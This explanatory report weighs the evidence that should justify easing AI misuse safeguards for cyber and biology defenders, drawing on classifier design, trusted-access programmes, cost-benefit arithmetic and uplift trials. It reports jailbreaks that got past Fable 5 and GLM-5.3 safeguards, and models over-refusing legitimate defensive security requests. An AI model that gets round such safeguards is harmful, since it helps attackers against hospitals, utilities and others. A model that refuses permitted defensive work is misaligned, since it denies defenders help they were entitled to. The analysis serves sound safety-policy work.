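# What evidence should justify easing AI misuse restrictions for the sake of defenders

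## What misuse restrictions are and how a developer eases them

Companies that build large AI models limit what people can do with them. A model that can find flaws in software can help someone break into a hospital's network, and a model that can plan laboratory work can help someone make a biological weapon. Developers therefore filter some requests, train their models to decline others, check who certain users are and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Such measures are misuse safeguards. They also hinder people who do protective work, such as security teams testing their own systems and biologists developing vaccines. An easing is a deliberate change that lets some or all users do things a safeguard used to block. During 2026 several developers eased some safeguards, for everyone or for vetted users, saying this would help defenders. Whether an easing is wise depends on what the developer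 knows beforehand, what it watches afterwards and what results would lead it to reverse the change.

The difficulty arises because a defender and an attacker can type the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a post by the company that makes ChatGPT, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may type that to patch the flaws, and an intruder who has copied the code may type it to exploit them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the developer of the Claude models, gives examples of the same problem in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Such skills and knowledge are called dual use because they are useful for both protection and attack.

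Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how this ambiguity affects defenders. They analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was defensive. The three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system, but none for help reading logs.

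Saying "I'm on the blue team" made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, but it is at least understandable, because an attacker can type the same sentence and a model that believed it would be easy to fool. The models are now old, and the sample included no attackers, so the study could not show how many harmful requests the models would have allowed, only how many harmless ones they blocked.

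### The layers of safeguard

Because developers can tell so little from the text of a request, they stack several safeguards that use different information. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model itself to decline requests. Its strength varies considerably between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

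Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests and answers, and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, describes a filter with two stages. First, a probe that uses little compute checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the filter combines the outputs of both stages to determine whether to block it.

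When classifiers block a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, the system usually sends it to a weaker model and notifies the user of the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, offensive cyber requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. The switch can remove nearly all of the stronger model's advantage. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that the company rates Fable 5.1's performance on such tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. This loss matters to a security team that needs the strongest model, though a student with a textbook question will hardly notice it.

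The remaining layers concern the person. A developer can check a user's identity and then relax other safeguards for that user. It can also monitor accounts for patterns of use, which can expose a plan spread over many requests that each look innocent. Anthropic may respond to suspected violations with a warning, a slower service, a suspension or a ban. Monitoring also affects the filters, so two people can get different answers to the same request. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one input to the company's blocking.

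### The safety margin and the four classes of cyber use

A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. Anthropic accepts more false positives to reduce misses. It sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin.

A diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a line from benign through ambiguous to harmful. For earlier models, blocking begins a short way inside the benign stretch. For Fable 5, Anthropic moved that point much further in, which widened the safety margin. The diagram also shows three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets past the classifier but stays within the margin, so the user obtains something that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful one reaches a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one reaches a whole range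 of them. Because a jailbreak has to cross the margin before it reaches anything dangerous, an easing that narrows the margin can weaken protection even if every request it newly allows is harmless.

Anthropic decides where cyber requests to Fable 5 fall on that line by sorting them into four classes. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system.

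| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading detection software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until there are better controls to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
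| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; most blocks are false positives |

The classes differ in the balance of advantage between attacker and defender. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but prohibits them because real attacks use them so often. In the high-risk class, only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish a professional from a criminal, and a classifier cannot detect either from the prompt. The table also describes how Anthropic intends its restrictions to work, which can differ from what users experience. For example, Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as benign, but its later help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models.

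### Four changes that all pass for loosening

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic presented this as a reduction in false positives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, described it as a loosening. Either description could be right, since the 85% figure is consistent with both.

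A classifier in effect gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold. Suppose it receives a million cyber requests in a week, 1,000 of them harmful. It blocks 20% of the harmless requests, about 200,000, and misses 5% of the harmful ones, or 50. The developer wants to block only 5% of the harmless requests. The developer could raise the threshold, but if the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier would then miss 20% of the harmful requests, or 200. Or the developer could retrain the classifier until the two curves are about a third further apart. The classifier would then block 5% of the harmless requests and still miss only 50 harmful ones. Either way, users would see about 150,000 fewer harmless requests blocked each week.

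So a more accurate classifier need not miss more harmful requests. Anthropic reports that its newer generation of classifiers resists jailbreaks better than the previous one and also refuses much less. Evidence for easing restrictions should include a comparison of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including jailbreak attempts. For the August change, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, which is reassuring but is not a miss rate. Its diagram also shows the blocking point moving across part of the safety margin, so the change looks like a mixture of better accuracy and a more permissive setting.

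A developer can also decide that a kind of request it used to block is now acceptable. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but kept blocking the same search in compiled binaries (programs in the form a computer runs), which it considers more commonly an offensive technique. Attackers can download open-source code too, so some of the newly allowed searches will aid attacks. Those searches may not show up in the classifier's measured error rate at all, because the developer now counts them as permitted.

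The effect of moving a boundary depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other tools they could use. Marginal risk follows from uplift, and is the risk a change adds to what attackers can already do with other available tools and models. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This evidence suggests that the marginal risk from the safeguard failure was small.

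Marginal risk also changes over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would add no risk. But when many developers judge risk this way, each can point to what its rivals already allow, and many small steps can add up to a large increase in the help available to attackers.

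A developer can exempt vetted users from some restrictions without changing the public's safeguards. A trusted access programme does this by giving them a more permissive model or weaker filters. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with some safeguards relaxed. Tests of the public filter don't measure the risks of such exemptions, which are that the wrong person passes the vetting, a thief takes over a legitimate user's account, or an approved firm passes its access on. The model may be a poor second check against these risks, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The relevant evidence is how often the vetting goes wrong and what approved users do with their access.

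Finally, a developer can train a model to refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI at first gave access only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The extra training also gave the model new abilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code, so uplift measurements on GPT-5.4 do not carry over to it. Training against one sort of refusal could also weaken others, so the developer has to test the new model across the full range of harmful requests, including those it should still refuse.

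Training can reduce refusals without accepting more risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. A more accurate classifier brings the same kind of improvement, but here it is made in the model itself. The same comparison of missed harmful requests would test it.

### What to ask of the evidence

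Proving that easing a restriction helped defenders takes a long time and may be impossible. In the meantime, developers rely on surrogate measures, which are quick to collect and stand in for the outcome that matters. For example, OpenAI reports that its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, has contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many attacks those fixes prevented, because nobody knows how many of the vulnerabilities an attacker would have used.

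Harm can also take time to appear. A developer can prepare for this by committing in advance to narrow or withdraw the easing if a specified result occurs. Few published terms include such a reversal trigger. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" a vetted user's access, but names no result that would require it to do so.

Three practices from fields that have had to act on incomplete evidence serve as precedents here. In conditional drug approval, a regulator lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but requires a further study to check whether the drug has the expected benefit. Drug safety surveillance collects reports of harm from drugs already on the market and can reveal side effects too rare to show up in a trial. Adaptive management, which comes from managing fisheries, wildlife and rivers, treats a policy such as a hunting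 quota as an experiment, monitors the result and adjusts the policy.

Each kind of evidence for easing a restriction must be judged on three questions. Does it show a benefit, meaning that defenders achieved something they otherwise would not have? Does it set an upper limit on the harm, which an absence of reported harm does not do? Would it reveal a mistake while the developer can still withdraw access and limit what attackers have gained from it?

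## A model of when easing a restriction does more good than harm

An easing helps the defenders it reaches, and it also helps any attackers who obtain the same access. A developer can weigh one effect against the other with a short sum:

*Net benefit = (admitted defenders × benefit to each) − (admitted attackers × added chance of a successful attack × loss if the attack succeeds)*

The word "added" limits the second half of the sum to marginal risk.

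The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe one year of a trusted access programme. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 10 are malicious. Vetting stops 9 of the 10 and admits 95% of the honest applicants, or about 9,490 people. Each admitted defender gains $2,000, for a total benefit of about $19 million. The one attacker who is admitted becomes 2 percentage points more likely to cause a major loss. If that loss would be $500 million, the expected harm is $10 million and easing the restriction does more good than harm. The expected harm rises to $100 million for a loss of $5 billion, which far exceeds the benefit. The benefit and the expected harm are equal when the loss would be about $950 million.

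| Loss if the attack succeeds | Expected harm | Net result | Added chance at which the easing would break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 million | +$9 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| $950 million | $19 million | About zero | 2 percentage points |
| $5 billion | $100 million | −$81 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | −$1.98 billion | 0.019 percentage points (about 1 in 5,300) |

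The break-even loss depends on the ratio of admitted defenders to admitted attackers. If vetting misses two attackers instead of one, the break-even loss drops to about $475 million. A stricter check that halves both groups doesn't change it, because the good and the harm shrink by the same proportion.

### When a rare catastrophe decides the result

A developer can count the people it admits and ask them what they gained. It knows less about how many attackers passed its vetting, because it learns only of those it later catches. Uplift experiments can roughly bound how much access raises an attacker's chance of success. But nobody has good data on the loss from a kind of attack that has never happened, and the estimate of that loss alone can determine whether easing the restriction does more good than harm.

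Suppose a successful attack would usually cost $100 million, far below the break-even point, but has a 1% chance of costing $100 billion. The average loss is then about $1.1 billion, and easing the restriction does more harm than good. If the chance of the worst case is 0.5% instead, the average loss is about $600 million, and easing does more good than harm. No study could establish which of the two probabilities is right for an event without precedent, and measuring the defenders' gains very carefully would hardly help.

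Experiments to measure the added chance run into a similar problem. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 300 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. With a $5 billion loss, the developer needs to show that the added chance is below 0.38 percentage points, which would take about 800 simulated attacks without a success. With a $100 billion loss, it would take about 16,000. Comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't would take even more.

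Biology and cyber need different standards mainly because misuse does different kinds of damage in each. Most cyberattacks do limited damage that the victim can repair, and they happen often enough to count. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the attacker's target, and the harm to the people it infects can't be reversed the way damage to a computer system can. In biology, then, an experiment that finds little uplift will rarely be enough to justify easing a restriction. The developer has to rely more on what stays blocked and who gets access.

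The subject is only a rough guide to how bad the worst case could be, though, since an attack on a power grid could be catastrophic and help with a routine cell culture could not. Restrictions can also cause catastrophic harm. If blocked requests slow vaccine research, they make the next pandemic worse, so a developer that counts unlikely disasters caused by attackers should also count unlikely disasters that defenders would have prevented.

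### Waiting and reversing

Even if the sum is positive, it may be better to wait for more information. In the example of the $5 billion loss, suppose the developer thinks there is a 95% chance that easing raises the probability of the loss by only 0.2 percentage points, and a 5% chance that it raises it by 2 points. Easing gains $9 million over the year in the first case and loses $81 million in the second. The average is a gain, so easing now is better than never easing, but two other policies are better still.

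| Policy | Average result over the year |
|---|---|
| Never ease | 0 |
| Ease now and never review | +$4.5 million |
| Wait three months for a study that settles the question, then ease only if the chance is small | +$6.4 million |
| Ease now, learn the answer after three months, and reverse if the chance is large | +$7.5 million |

Easing now with a review is better than waiting because defenders lose no time in the likely case. This holds only if reversing the decision stops the harm. If an attacker can take everything useful in the first week, such as a working exploit or a laboratory protocol, closing the account in the third month prevents no harm, and easing with a review is no better than easing without one.

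It also assumes that the developer learns the answer from the easing itself. Even if the added chance is 2 percentage points a year, the chance of an added successful attack in the first three months is only about 1 in 200. Three months without one would be almost equally likely in both cases, so the developer would have to learn from attempts and patterns of use instead.

In this example, waiting for a study is no longer worthwhile if the study takes nearly six months. That limit shortens proportionally if the easing would bring benefits for less than a year, for example because other models were about to catch up.

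### Theories of attack and defence

The sum counts defenders' gains and attackers' gains separately, but they interact, because an attacker cannot use a flaw that a defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled this interaction in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and concluded that, for software, attackers benefit at first and defenders later as both sides invest more.

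Their model counts zero days, which are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, then:

*Expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

The number of flaws the attacker can exploit is the number it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender misses. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defender has found nearly all of them.

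The same formula shows why it matters who gets access. If each side initially finds 10 flaws, the attacker has 9 zero days. A public easing that raises both sides to 50 flaws increases that number to 25, while a trusted access programme that raises only the defender to 50 reduces it to 5.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort and that no new flaws appear. The pattern still holds when Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for overlapping discoveries and diminishing returns. Overlap favours defenders and seems likely when both sides use similar AI models. The model also assumes that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker once the defender finds it. This assumption is a bigger problem for decisions about easing restrictions, because finding a flaw is much quicker than installing a fix on every affected computer.

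Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss the security researcher Eric Rescorla's contrary argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defensive searching barely reduces the attackers' supply. The formula gives this result when there are very many flaws. With 10,000 flaws and 50 found by each side, the attacker keeps nearly all 50. So the disagreement is largely about how many flaws there are relative to how many defenders can find. AI tools help defenders find more, but quickly written new code also adds flaws.

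In some conflicts the balance may never shift towards defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its missile, 10 interceptors fired at 10 missiles let 5 through on average, and 100 fired at 100 let 50 through. The number getting through keeps growing because interceptors can miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The software result probably does not carry over to pathogens, because identifying a dangerous pathogen does not make it harmless the way patching a flaw does.

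Other writers doubt that the balance will shift dramatically. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares such worries to past predictions that dwindling oil supplies would bring down civilisation. On that analogy, a rise in attacks would draw more money into defence, as high oil prices drew money into new supply. Another argument for stability is that deaths in conflict show no apparent long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. That seems right, because if attacks become easier but their outcomes become harder to predict, countries may start fewer wars. Even if the balance eventually recovers, a developer deciding whether to ease a restriction has to consider the months or years before it does.

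### Differential access

A 2025 proposal called differential access gives developers a three-level procedure for strengthening only the defender. For low-risk abilities, developers promote access, which can include releasing a model openly. For medium-risk abilities, they manage access, giving more to defenders who pass stricter checks. For the most dangerous abilities, they deny access by default and admit only a select few.

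To choose a level, a developer rates the model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score from any area. It then rates defenders on how securely they can use the model and how much others depend on them. A maker of operating systems might get almost unrestricted access. An independent researcher might be allowed to use the model to write a demonstration exploit but not to plan a campaign against a named target. At the strictest level, the developer can run the model and share the findings with defenders instead of giving any outsider access.

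This procedure works well when benefits are very uneven, as they can be here. The $2,000 average in the worked example could come from one engineer whose fix protects a billion phones and thousands of people who gain almost nothing. Admitting the engineer first captures much of the benefit at little risk. However, the procedure can shut out water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are frequent targets but often lack the staff to use a powerful model securely. The organisations that are admitted also become more attractive to thieves.

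The proposal also acknowledges that access levels are difficult to justify or calibrate without a rigorous threat model for each field, meaning an account of who would attack, how, at what cost and with what result. Without one, the proposal uses the capability score as a stand-in for risk. But a model's skill is weak evidence of how many attackers will get through vetting or how much damage they would do. The score also depends on how the model is tested. On one set of hacking exercises, researchers raised the success rate from 72% or less to 95% by improving the prompts and tools around the models. A developer can therefore follow the whole procedure and still have only a rough guess at the harm from easing a restriction.

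### "Attackers will soon have it anyway"

Some people argue that restrictions achieve little because attackers will soon have equally good open-weight models. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance that it is no longer possible to limit powerful offensive abilities to benign users.

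How long a restriction holds attackers back depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated that the best open-weight model for cyber, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

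The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

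Estimates of the lag in general ability tend to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months as of May 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives 93 days for the best open-weight model in December. A developer that used the general figure for a cyber decision could underestimate attackers' lag by half.

Averages can also hide the ability that matters. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis from late September, reported that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced its first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that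 safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

The short gap before an open-weight model catches up makes the decision less important but does not change which choice is right, because both defenders and attackers can download that model. Suppose an equally good one will arrive in six and a half months. In the worked example, the defenders' gain from easing then falls from $19 million to about $10 million, and the attacker's added chance falls in the same proportion, from 2 percentage points to about 1.1. The break-even loss is therefore still $950 million.

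The argument is much stronger when an equally good open-weight model is already available and defenders have trouble using it. A hospital may lack the hardware to run it or have rules against software from its maker, while such rules are unlikely to stop a criminal group. The criminals may even prefer the open-weight model, since nobody can monitor their use or close their account. Easing the restriction could then help defenders a lot and attackers very little. But this argument only justifies releasing abilities that the open-weight model already has, which may be months behind those of the developer's newest model.

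Comparing each change with what is already available also lets the baseline drift. Suppose developers accept any easing that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Ten such steps, each measured against the one before, can add up to 2 points, the whole increase in the worked example, without any developer breaking the rule. The least careful developer has the most influence on the baseline, and an open-weight release raises it permanently because nobody can recall the copies. Developers could limit the drift by measuring every easing against the tools available on a fixed date as well as against today's.

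It is also unclear how much harm the current baseline does. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in late October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and noted that finding an exploit is only one step towards causing harm. Disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, because they rise when defenders find more flaws.

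### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary lead and that delay wastes it. In the blog post *The Defender's Window*, its president, Brockman, wrote that OpenAI began releasing its cyber abilities only to trusted defenders to put them ahead of attackers. Open-weight models, he wrote, have since come within a few months of the best models, so defenders should use AI to find and fix old flaws now. As a small example, he asked an OpenAI model to check a simple personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour.

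OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with outside supporters, likewise describes a "limited window" and asks governments to expand trusted access faster. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt, but the argument may still be correct.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that restrictions achieve little. If defenders benefit greatly from having better tools for six months, then keeping those tools from attackers for six months is also valuable. Defenders have this advantage only because attackers lack access. The argument therefore supports admitting more vetted defenders, but it is a poor reason to loosen safeguards for the general public, since that would give both sides the tools at the same time.

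A long study is harder to justify when the benefits of easing last for less time. If they last six and a half months instead of a year, the study in the earlier example is worth waiting for only if it finishes within about three months.

A lead is useful only if defenders install fixes before it ends. Suppose again that it lasts six and a half months. A company that needs one month to install a fix after finding a flaw benefits from everything it finds in the first five and a half months. A hospital that needs four months benefits only from what it finds in the first two and a half. If the developer grants access two months late, the company loses about a third of its useful time and the hospital loses four-fifths. An organisation that needs seven months gains nothing from the lead, even if the developer grants access on time.

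Fixes can also help attackers before users install them, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could steal files from a victim's computer just by getting the victim to visit a malicious website. So if easier access leads defenders to publish many more fixes and users still install them slowly, attackers may gain more usable flaws for a while.

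The slowest organisations are often the ones the public depends on. OpenAI notes that many of the people defending water, electricity and local government systems have limited staff and budgets and look after complex, ageing equipment. In its open letter, it asks AI companies to give these defenders funding, training and hands-on support as well as access to models. It also suggests that security companies measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. Unlike the number of people admitted to a programme, those measures would show whether defenders are using their lead.

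## Experiments on how much AI helps attackers

Researchers cannot watch real attackers to measure how much easing a restriction raises the chance that an attack succeeds, so they set tasks that resemble parts of an attack. Some experiments test people working with a model, and others test a model working alone. In biology, the experiments with people matter most because someone still has to do the laboratory work. In cyber, a model can now carry out much of an attack by itself.

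### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group gets AI models and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare how many people in each succeed. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use AI might also be more skilled or determined, and the control group keeps researchers from crediting the AI with help that people could have found through a search engine.

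In a careful trial, researchers also choose the main outcome in advance, so that nobody can pick the most striking of many results afterwards. Graders shouldn't know which participants had access to AI.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and how often they succeed. A trial of a task that almost everyone fails has little power, because each group has only a few successes and their numbers can easily differ by chance.

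*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no coaching or written protocols. The 77 people in the AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

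The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across all the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely,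 with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial had much less statistical power than planned. Its designers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from roughly 7% to 12%.

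The result was still informative. If AI had helped as much as the designers expected, the trial would probably have shown it. Forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish. In a commentary published by METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, one of the trial's organisers wrote that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

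### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more in a study of written and coding tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio.

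On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts without it scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and long-form tasks and were assigned at random. Some participants had experience writing prompts or evaluating models. These weaknesses probably don't explain all of such a large effect, but its size could be quite different among other novices.

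Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, which goes further than the evidence. A participant who didn't mention a refusal may never have asked for anything the model was meant to refuse, and test questions are a poor substitute for a sustained attempt to make a weapon.

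### Why the two results differ

Models can often answer written tests by themselves. On several of the tests, models working alone scored higher than novices using them, so the novices could gain a lot by copying the models' answers. Laboratory work also takes a steady hand and the ability to see that cells look unhealthy, which novices can't copy from a model. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work.

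Novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Refusals are less likely to explain the trial's small effect, since the models ran without classifiers.

Laboratory trials and question-based tests also score outcomes differently. A person who completes most of a laboratory procedure still counts as a failure, while each test question is scored separately. Suppose a procedure has five independent steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five more than doubles, from about 3% to 8%, but a trial that counts only complete successes would need hundreds of people to detect the increase.

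The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to carry out an attack, and the computer study about planning and troubleshooting. A developer that relaxed its biology safeguards based only on the laboratory trial would be assuming that attackers will always lack practical skill, but an attacker with laboratory training may need only the kind of help that the computer study measured.

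### Cyber tests of a model working alone

Hardly any comparable evidence exists for people carrying out cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on exercises from a national competition. Because the study had one participant and no control group, it can show how a novice works with such a tool but not how much the tool helps.

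The strongest evidence comes from tests in which a model attacks a system without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes attacks on two simulated company networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers, covers attacks on real software and devices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds exploit benchmarks, which test whether a model can turn standard sets of flaws into working attacks. It also includes longer tests that human experts supervised but did not guide.

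| Test of a model alone | Result | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10 | The networks had no defenders, and the model started with access |
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | Astra scored 100% | The model received a description of each flaw and its fix |
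| Irregular's FrontierCyber: real software and hardware | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | Some targets had protections switched off |
| OpenAI's supervised tests on a browser and an operating system | Astra built working exploits for both, using flaws nobody knew about | The model received the source code and had no defender to avoid |

Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The perfect score on ExploitBench may also reflect flaws memorized from training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

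These tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI limits how much text a model can process on its shorter tasks to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate how long a task they can handle. On the simulated networks, AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond the largest budget it tested. The results in the table came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested, which never completed the second network. So a developer needs to test the exact version it plans to release, even when the name has not changed.

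Government institutes also test the models that attackers could use instead, which helps estimate marginal risk. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to release with open weights, and found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest closed models.

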